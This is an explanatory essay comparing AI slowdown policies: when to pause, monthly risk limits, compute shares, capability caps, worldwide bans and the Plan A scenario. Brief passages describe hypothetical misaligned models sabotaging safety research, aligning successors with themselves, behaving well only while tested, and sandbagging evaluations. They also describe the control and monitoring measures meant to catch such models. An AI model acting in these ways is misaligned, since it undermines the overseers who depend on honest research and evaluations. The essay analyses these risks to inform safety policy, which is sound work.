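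In Gan's model, the best length for a single pause is always either zero or the full 12 months. If the first month helps, later months do too, because the knowledge gained so far also makes waiting safer. The remaining question is when to start the pause.

### The case for an early start

Safety knowledge protects every later system, so the sooner researchers have it, the more systems it protects. Waiting is also less dangerous while the systems in use are weak. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause therefore reduces risk less the later it comes in the 18-month takeoff, and from month 15.9 onwards it raises the risk.

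The table applies Gan's equations and illustrative inputs to several starting dates. The middle columns are in units of cumulative hazard. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe if the developer pauses for 12 months and then resumes at its old pace. If the developer never pauses, the chance is 75%.

| Pause starts | Gain from a month's research | Danger of a month's waiting | Net value of the month | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
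|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| Month 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

Starting the pause six months in loses only three percentage points. But by month 17 the danger of waiting has risen nearly eightyfold, and a year's pause would be much worse than none because the developer would keep a very dangerous model in use throughout.

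Faster safety research only slightly delays the point at which a pause stops being worthwhile. That point comes at month 16.7 if the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research, and at month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers, even though safety research is then less than a quarter as fast.

Waiting may also become more dangerous for reasons outside the AI companies. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe could rise substantially as AI makes the relevant skills more widely available, which is a reason to start any pause earlier.

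A delay planned for later may also never happen. The AI Futures Project warns that the government could change its mind, or that AI could pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that the planned starting point has arrived. Starting early would set a precedent and give officials practice.

None of this settles whether to start today. Gan's month 0 is roughly the point at which the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin. Its members' median estimates for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think aggressive pacing now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good, but they all favour trying out a moderate version immediately.

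### The case for a late start

Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and some of what researchers learn from weak ones may not carry over.

The AI Futures Project argues that time is more valuable late in takeoff, because going too fast is most dangerous then and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It therefore objects to rules that hold capability research to a constant share of computing power, since most of the time these rules add comes at fairly low capability levels. But it acknowledges that time at those levels could be valuable if developers can't stop rivals from stealing or copying their models, because the rivals would have less to take.

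Bostrom makes a more detailed case for a late pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His multiphase model divides the wait into two parts. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he leaves loosely defined, is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any further delay before full deployment. Safety research makes moderate progress in Phase 1, when nobody can test the system that will eventually matter. Phase 2 then has four stages:

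- For a few weeks or months, progress is very fast, because researchers can finally examine and adjust the real system.
- For about a year, it stays fast, with help from advanced AI tools.
- For several years, it slows to about the Phase 1 rate as the easier problems run out.
- After that, it is very slow.

Suppose the launch risk is 50%, and a year of research removes 10% of that risk before AGI exists but 60% in the first year afterwards. These rates are assumed for illustration and don't come from Bostrom. A year's delay before AGI lowers the launch risk to 45%, while the same delay afterwards lowers it to 20%.

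For many combinations of initial risk and research speed, Bostrom finds that the best pause in Phase 2 lasts months or a few years. If people can also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, it is sometimes best to shorten it so that they reach the productive early part of Phase 2 sooner. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan launches it after 1.3 years, including any pause.

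Bostrom counts only people already alive. This strongly affects how long to wait and whether to speed up Phase 1, but it matters much less for when to use a fixed delay, because pausing for a year before AGI or a year after it leads to the same launch date. If the yearly death rate is the same in both phases, the same number of people die waiting either way, so the better choice is the one that makes the launch safer.

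### What decides between them

Gan tests the two main arguments for waiting by assuming that research productivity triples over the takeoff period, that half of early knowledge loses its value by the end, or both. The developer again moves the freed computing power to safety research for 12 months, then follows its original path a year late.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
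|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Higher productivity alone doesn't justify waiting, because an immediate pause removes almost 90% of later hazard, so better research could remove little more. If half the knowledge fades, an immediate pause removes only about two thirds of the hazard from the last and most dangerous model. If productivity also triples, a pause that starts in month 9.2 removes nearly four fifths of that hazard. Capability has covered only 18% of its range by then, so few dangerous steps have been taken without protection.

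Even if research becomes much more productive and early findings fade, waiting lowers the risk by only about three percentage points compared with starting at once. If productivity stays the same and all early knowledge still applies, waiting until month 9.2 raises the risk by about nine points, from 15% to 24%. On these illustrative numbers, waiting makes sense only for someone at least three-quarters sure that the first case is the real one.

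Gan's latest best start is still much earlier than the pause Bostrom recommends. In Bostrom's model, all the danger from AI comes at launch, so a finished system adds none until it is deployed. In Gan's scenario, about half the danger has passed by month 17, and keeping the current model in use is very dangerous.

The value of a late pause therefore depends heavily on how well developers can contain a strong model. Suppose a developer pausing in month 17 could contain its model so well that the state hazard fell to zero. A month's pause would then be worth 0.057 instead of −0.126. That is about half its value in month 0, so safety research would have to be about twice as productive in month 17 to make up the difference. It could well be, but researchers would need access to the model to study it, and that access makes perfect containment harder. The model might also sabotage research it helps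 with.

Gan also compares rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. An early pause that moves computing power to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. Making developers do capability research with old models, which causes most of its delay near the end, changes that chance by anywhere from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Late delay does well when safety research becomes more productive as capability or computing power grows. It also does well if the danger continues after the takeoff period, because knowledge gained at the end then lowers the risk from that point on.

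### Using up a lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down by itself until its nearest rival catches up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where the developer accepts that it will fall behind. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. If the case for caution is very clear, the rival might also agree to stop when it catches up, extending the pause.

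The main limit on a delay is the length of the developer's lead over its competitors. Carlsmith points out that this lead might be short if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to build a lead they intend to use for safety. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

In Gan's scenario, a three-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%, while a full-year pause would lower it to 40%. Even the smaller reduction is optimistic for a developer acting alone, because the calculation assumes that no one else moves ahead during the pause.

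A large advantage in computing power lasts longer, but better methods gradually reduce it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a broad pause, as Carlsmith notes, but a pause by one developer would slow everyone else's research much less.

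If developers use up their lead early, they also won't have it later, when they may have clearer evidence of danger. But going at full speed doesn't necessarily preserve the lead. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out hackers working for a foreign state, so China could obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company builds it. Slowing capability research while improving security as fast as possible might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

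### Signs that a pause is too early or too late

Developers won't know in advance how long the takeoff period will last, so they can't simply pick a month. Bostrom also models a policy that responds to safety tests. In the model, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

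One such test at the outset would move the average estimated risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed, or to about 80% if it failed. But a few passes can't show that a system is safe enough, because a system with a 10% risk would pass nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk would pass eight times out of ten. Real tests could be even less informative if a misaligned system can recognise them and behave well until they are over.

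A pause has probably come too early if researchers can't get any existing model to show the failures they worry about, or if their findings repeatedly don't hold for the next model. Another sign is that safety teams have run out of useful experiments and mostly need stronger models to study. Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help more.

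The clearest sign that a delay has come late is that developers can't safely use their current model even for safety research. If serious incidents continue at the same rate after capability research stops, much of the danger comes from systems already in use, and waiting does nothing to remove it. A delay is also late if AI systems do so much of the research that nobody can tell whether they are sabotaging it, or if a rival already has an equally dangerous model.

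Developers in that position need to do more than stop building stronger systems. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to align the next one with itself instead of with humans. Slowing down would probably help, but it is more important to stop using the misaligned model until the company has good safeguards.

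## Setting a limit on risk per month

A company can slow down and still keep a misaligned model in use. A legal limit on risk per month would cover that model too, and the company could comply by withdrawing it, guarding it better or slowing down. Such a limit is the most direct way to lower the hazard rate, but somebody has to work out what that rate is.

The AI Futures Project proposed a limit on risk per month in August 2026 as one of four options for regulating American developers. It calls the options tentative and says it spent less than a week on them.

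### The four options

The first option is a temporary pause on making the most capable models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The pause needs almost no preparation, but the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile AI-generated data for later training and find cheaper ways to run existing models.

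The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If a company used this share to improve capabilities, it would pay for the work and its competitors could use the results for free. But companies may not want to run safety experiments on production code if they have to publish it, which could make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules work.

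*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that setting aside a share of computing power for safety research slows development only if that share would otherwise have gone to capability research rather than to customers.

The third option limits which models companies can use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor with itself. The public would also probably get each model before its developer could use it to build the next. The rule has less effect when AI improves slowly, so people who doubt that AI will improve quickly have less reason to object. Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before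 using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The fourth option is the risk limit. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and could require the average to stay below 1% a month. The proposal refers to existential risk, but its worked example counts only an irreversible AI takeover.

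The AI Futures Project considers a monthly risk limit the best option if governments can carry it out well, because it rewards a slowdown only when the slowdown makes people safer. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms that need ten times as much computing power, since doing so would lower each company's assessed risk.

### How 1% a month adds up

In the worked example behind Gan's scenario, assessors expect the risk limit to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The AI Futures Project says this means an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

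These numbers are consistent only if the danger lasts about 17 months. A 40% chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, and three companies at 1% each add 0.03 a month. But takeoff lasts 18 months even at full speed, and the limit is supposed to lengthen it. The footnote to the 1% figure discusses how to define a takeover but gives no duration. If the limit added a year, the risk would have to average about 0.57% a month per company to keep the total at 40%.

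The table shows the chance of catastrophe with three companies at a constant monthly risk. The rates are illustrative.

| Monthly risk per company | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 42% | 59% | 83% |
| 0.57% | 19% | 26% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 5% | 9% | 16% |

A limit per company also lets the total risk grow with the number of companies. Six companies, each at 1% a month, would bring the chance of catastrophe over 18 months to 66%.

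The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a 1% monthly risk is enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over the month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. The proposed limit is so loose because of competition with China. One suggestion is to set the limit at the lowest risk the United States could achieve alone, then tighten it if China regulates too and relax it if China speeds up.

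The legal maximum would also be higher than the 1% average, because the early months of takeoff are probably safer than the later ones.

### Keeping both a risk limit and a deadline

A government that fears losing its lead also has to limit delay. Gan asks whether it can promise to limit both risk and delay. In the scenario from earlier sections, the risk limit is a total hazard rate of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The delay limit is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

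Whether a developer can meet both depends on safety productivity. Without any safety research, the last model of the takeoff period would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard nearly six times. If a developer puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity. Let a be the true productivity as a fraction of the fitted one. Then:

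Months needed = ln(2.82/0.0492)/(0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2/a

The developer has at most 30 months, which is 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus 12 of permitted delay. So a must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. If a is lower, the developer can't keep both promises under any policy. Safety research at its usual share of computing power therefore has to lower later hazard by at least 4.8% a month, which is 0.57 times the fitted figure of 8.3%.

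Even that is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the models. Gan finds a policy that would work in practice and keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69, or 5.8% a month. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original full-speed path a year late. By then, that path takes only an eighth of its computing power, so the rest can go to safety. If a is exactly 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Gan doesn't establish whether any policy would work if a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

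Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months under this policy. They would lose only 13% of the value of five years of AI services, because most of that value comes in the later years, when models are better and computing power is more plentiful. Over the first two years alone, they would lose all of the value. In the model, computing power keeps growing throughout the 30 months, although a real company would have trouble buying chips for that long without customers.

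Better evidence about safety research would reduce how much customers lose when the promises are kept. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted level, 7.5 months of safety research at the start would be enough. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8%.

Gan gets the same thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 when the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of the estimated 75%, if the limit falls in proportion. But the thresholds depend on early research continuing to protect later models. If half of the knowledge from that research loses its value over the takeoff period, productivity would have to be 1.07 times the fitted figure for the policy to work, so it would fail even if the fitted figure were right.

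### When a monthly limit raises the total risk

If the government dropped the deadline, a developer could comply with the limit by slowing down. Gan simulates a developer that slows down just enough to comply and moves the freed computing power to safety research. In each row, Gan rescales the scenario so that the chance of catastrophe at full speed stays at 75%.

| Productivity relative to the fitted value | Longest delay to any capability level | Chance of catastrophe under the limit |
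|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 64.5% |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 82% |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 95% |

Even at the fitted productivity, the limit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 10 points, far from the 40% in the AI Futures Project's example. At half that productivity, the limit makes the total risk higher than at full speed, because the developer spends so many extra months close to the limit.

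That result depends partly on the rescaling. If weaker safety research also makes a full-speed takeoff more dangerous, halving the productivity of that research raises the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 94%, and the limit on monthly risk lowers the chance to 88%. But the delay is then about 33 months, far more than the lead allows.

A monthly limit can also rule out the best date for a pause. In Gan's case where research productivity rises and knowledge fades, the best 12-month pause starts in month 9.2 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. But under a monthly limit of 0.15, about three times as high as the one above, researchers don't learn enough during that pause to keep the last models within the limit. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet the limit, and the best of them lowers the chance by 43 percentage points.

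The limit by itself guarantees very little. Over at most 30 months, a hazard rate capped at 0.0492 a month adds up to no more than 1.48, so the chance of catastrophe can't exceed about 77%. That ceiling is slightly higher than the 75% risk of going at full speed with no limit. The actual risk can be much lower, as it is under the policy that starts with a year of safety research, but a developer can also comply by simply slowing down, which leaves the risk far higher than under that policy.

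Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 40%, three companies would share a cumulative hazard of 0.51, however long the takeoff period lasted. Every month with a dangerous model in use would use up some of the budget, so companies would have a reason to withdraw such models quickly. Under a monthly limit, they get a new allowance each month. The budget doesn't solve the deadline problem, since researchers still need time to make the last models safe.

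Budgets have drawbacks too. A company could use up its whole share on one reckless training run, so governments might want a monthly limit as well. A company that had used up its share without a catastrophe would also ask for more. It could fairly argue that the past risk is over and that only future risk should matter. If a government accepted this argument every time, the budget would no longer limit the total risk a company could take.

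### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for rules that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out beneficial or harmful, and it can't reverse any step. The firm learns about the dangers both by scaling up, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

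A speed limit in this model is a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator revises the cap as it learns more, and sets it at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's.

If the firm has no private information, the cap leads to the path the regulator would have chosen, which is the best the regulator can do. If the firm has learned something worrying, it may go more slowly than the cap allows, and the proof shows that this never leaves society worse off. Among rules with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. The same results hold when people can also use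 the time to make the technology safer.

A cap on capability is attractive for AI because the regulator could enforce it without knowing each company's monthly hazard, though it would still have to judge the danger when setting the cap. The model also includes only one firm and no rival country, so it leaves out the competition that makes the AI Futures Project willing to accept a 40% risk.

### Can anyone measure the risk?

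To enforce a limit of 1% a month, assessors would need to tell 1% from, say, 3%. The nearest existing practice is METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, even though Anthropic had shared unpublished material.

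Anthropic's next report, in August, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In an October 2026 review of that section, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

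This is a poor basis for a legal limit. An estimate that is low because models aren't yet very capable may be out of date when the next model arrives, and a limit can't work if the assessors might miss a rise in risk. The withheld examples support giving assessors the same access as employees, but a limit would also require numbers instead of ratings such as "low". The AI Futures Project points out that an existing METR risk report contains no quantitative estimates.

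Assessors could be wrong about the monthly risk by a factor of ten for years without anyone finding out. If three companies each pose a 1% risk a month, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 70%. If each poses a 0.1% risk, the chance is 96%. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only 1.4 times as likely under the lower estimate, which makes it weak evidence that the lower estimate is right.

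The choice of assessors could therefore decide the result. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk at 0.2% a month and a fourth puts it at 5%. With equal weights, the average is 1.4%, and the company fails. If the fourth assessor is replaced by one who agrees with the other three, the average falls to 0.2%, and the company passes. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors, and warns that a government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it dislikes. Minimum shares of computing power are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company, and corruption is easier to spot.

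Assessors would also need to agree on what counts as a takeover. If the definition required a billion deaths, governments might have lost the power to intervene by the time it was met. Earlier signs, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's own data centre, would be more useful, but they are vaguer and people may disagree about them.

### Limits on capability

Capability may be easier to measure than risk. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

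Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. Developers would measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They would agree not to go below a given score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

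Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that the score leaves out what models gain later from reinforcement learning, such as skill at solving science problems and writing code. If developers had to limit only pretraining, they would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score after pretraining, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. Each company also measures perplexity on its own private code, so the companies' scores aren't comparable.

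Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast AI would still progress under a perplexity limit. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as frontier capability (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to those models, especially if the limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

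Perplexity could still be useful alongside other measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of them, and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computing power because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking a broader index that includes some private tests. It also suggests checking whether companies have trained models to underperform on the tests. One way to check is to retrain the models on the tested skills.

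But even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show how dangerous it is to stay at the limit. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a developer that stopped at the start of the takeoff period would face a chance of catastrophe of less than 3% over the following year. If it stopped just before the end, the state hazard would be about 0.6 a month, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe in the first month. So the limit has to come early enough for developers to stay there safely. Before anyone raises it, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the next level, and METR's reviews suggest that outside assessors can't yet do that with much confidence.

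## Comparing partial measures with all-or-nothing strategies

If outside assessors can't yet judge whether safeguards are good enough for a more capable system, one response is to build no such system until they can. A worldwide ban would do that, and it is one of three strategies meant to end the danger for good. The second is to use an aligned AI to stop anyone from building a misaligned one. The AI Futures Project has proposed the third, a long delay with an intended end. Supporters of these strategies can reasonably ask why anyone should work on measures that leave the danger in place.

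### A worldwide ban

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty for the kind of ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, while letting people keep using today's systems. The treaty would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

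The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers could train an unmonitored model as capable as one at today's prohibited limit in a little over four years.

A ban by one country would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues think the United States could gain about six months by stopping alone, and that a pact with China would last perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead, so they want strict enforcement. They are not sure that world leaders will see the danger, but think a ban is realistic if they do.

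Neither group counts the ban itself as success. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to survive the transition to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the ban once alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the system. They want governments to be ready to wait decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

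### Using an aligned system to stop the others

The strategy in *AGI Ruin*, often called a "pivotal act", relies on one developer with a powerful aligned system rather than on a treaty. It succeeds if nobody can build a dangerous system afterwards.

But the developer has to solve alignment while others race, before it can use this strategy. If it wrongly believes its system is aligned, the attempt causes the catastrophe. Suppose carrying on as before gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving. Then launching the system now is better only if the system has more than a 50% chance of being both aligned and able to stop the others.

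A less drastic version would use weaker AI to gain a military or economic advantage and then impose restrictions on other countries. Carlsmith places such plans at the opposite end of a range from fully voluntary treaties. A strategy Amodei described in 2024 falls in between, with a coalition of democracies using both rewards and pressure to bring other countries in. Carlsmith worries that rivals might go to war over plans of this kind, and that whoever carried one out would hold far too much power. Scher and colleagues estimate that one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence built under present conditions. Humanity could avoid catastrophe, as defined here, and still end up under a permanent dictatorship.

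### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the plan works. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that both countries can inspect. This would cover an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans.

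Those systems then work on alignment. Their developers don't assume the systems are aligned, so they keep them in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Around 2040, once people are very certain the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while humans still make ordinary policy. The AIs can then take as long as they need to prepare for superintelligence, even until 2100, because they can prevent the wars and broken agreements that make a long wait dangerous.

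Plan A treats the danger as over once trustworthy AIs can protect the agreement, which could be long before anyone builds superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the agreement will eventually fail, so the plan aims to reach that point within a decade or two. The paper notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before they lapsed, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would probably need more than ten years to gain a decisive lead, but it would eventually gain one.

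The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, so it is weak evidence of how likely the plan is to be adopted. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would believe in a race to superintelligence by 2028, and thought a government that did would simply take over the AI companies. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario's economic growth too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower.

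### When a few more years change nothing

The best argument for ignoring partial measures is that they may not give researchers enough time to make AI safe. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that it took more than 60 years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Suppose that alignment takes exactly 30 years and that dangerous systems will arrive in five. A measure that gives researchers two more years still leaves them 23 years short, so it does not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

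This reasoning is valid, but it depends on knowing how long alignment will take. If F(T) is the chance that alignment takes no more than T years, a measure that extends the time available from T years to T + d raises the chance of success by:

F(T + d) − F(T)

The value of an extra year is therefore the chance that researchers finish in that year. If the time needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 years, each extra year is worth 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points. The table shows what two extra years are worth under several assumptions about the time needed.

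| Time alignment needs | Chance of success with 5 years | With 7 years | Value of two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Anywhere from 20 to 40 years | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Anywhere from 0 to 60 years | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.3 points |
| Anywhere from 0 to 30 years | 16.7% | 23.3% | 6.7 points |

The average is 30 years in each of the top three rows, so a high average doesn't make short delays worthless. They are worthless only to someone who rules out a solution in the sixth or seventh year, which requires a lot of confidence about a problem nobody has solved. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions the book doesn't settle.

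Uncertainty about the deadline has a similar effect. Suppose alignment takes exactly 30 years, but dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40. Researchers then have a 25% chance of finishing in time, and delaying the systems by two years raises that to 30%.

Even with both dates fixed, applying the argument to one measure at a time leads to the wrong conclusion. Thirteen measures that each added two years would turn five years into 31, which is enough. A government that rejected each measure because it looked useless alone would never get the 31 years.

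Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for far too little. He still saw some value in a short delay, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he called the pause "an improvement on the margin".

The deadline argument, however, makes a ban look better compared with a short delay. Suppose a ban has a 10% chance of adoption and a 5% yearly chance of lapsing, research continues at its normal pace, and dangerous systems arrive five years after the ban ends. If alignment needs exactly 30 years, the ban must last 25 years, and it has a 29% chance of doing so if adopted. Pursuing the ban is then worth 2.9 percentage points, while a guaranteed two-year delay is worth nothing. If the time needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 years, the ban is worth 4.8 points and the delay is worth 6.7. On these assumed numbers,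 the ban is the better choice for anyone more than 40% sure that alignment needs the full 30 years.

### Counting progress in log-odds

People who think survival is very unlikely have trouble seeing the point of small improvements, since doubling a tiny chance leaves it tiny. In an April Fools' Day post in 2022, Yudkowsky suggested that they measure progress by the log-odds of humanity's survival, and he described each gain as dying with more dignity. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

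Adding one bit of log-odds doubles the odds of survival, which raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. In the two-rate model the odds of survival are μ to λ, where λ is the hazard rate, so halving the hazard rate adds one bit however bad the situation is. A partial measure can therefore score a full bit even when it hardly changes the probability of survival.

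Measuring progress in bits of log-odds doesn't change which option is best, because whatever raises the probability of survival most also raises its log-odds most. But averaging bits over different views of the world can lead people to choose the wrong project. Suppose someone thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. One project would add a full bit in the 0.1% case and nothing in the other, while another would add half a bit only in the 50% case. The first project adds more bits on average, but it raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the second.

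In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's aim but dislikes the slogan "die with dignity". He borrows an alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a player who is far behind should work out which cards ("outs") could still win the game and play as if one of them will come, rather than try to lose by less. Ladish considers this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name. His possible outs include new alignment methods and policies that allow more time.

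Taken literally, the card-game advice favours all-or-nothing strategies, because a player who knows that only one card can win should stake everything on drawing it. Several commenters objected that card players can work out which cards would save them, whereas nobody knows all of humanity's "outs", or ways it might survive. One out might be that the situation is less dire than it looks, in which case ordinary good play does better than a desperate gamble. Another commenter warned that a hundred people pursuing different outs could easily interfere with one another. Ladish accepted that he didn't know of any outs, and said he was working on things that they might require.

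Holden Karnofsky disputes the starting point in *Success without dignity*, where he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stops growing and has no surprising breakthroughs. He argues that aligning roughly human-level AI might be easy, or that simple precautions might be enough, such as training some AIs to report dangers in others. The human-level systems could then help find a way to align stronger ones with few extra resources, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough that governments act. He thinks none of the main objections is more than 50% likely to be right.

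Karnofsky compares imperfect precautions to a bed net with holes in it, which can still prevent malaria. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he argues that small improvements in alignment research, standards, information security or the conduct of careful AI developers could each noticeably raise the odds of avoiding catastrophe. A big enough success in one area might make up for failures in the other three.

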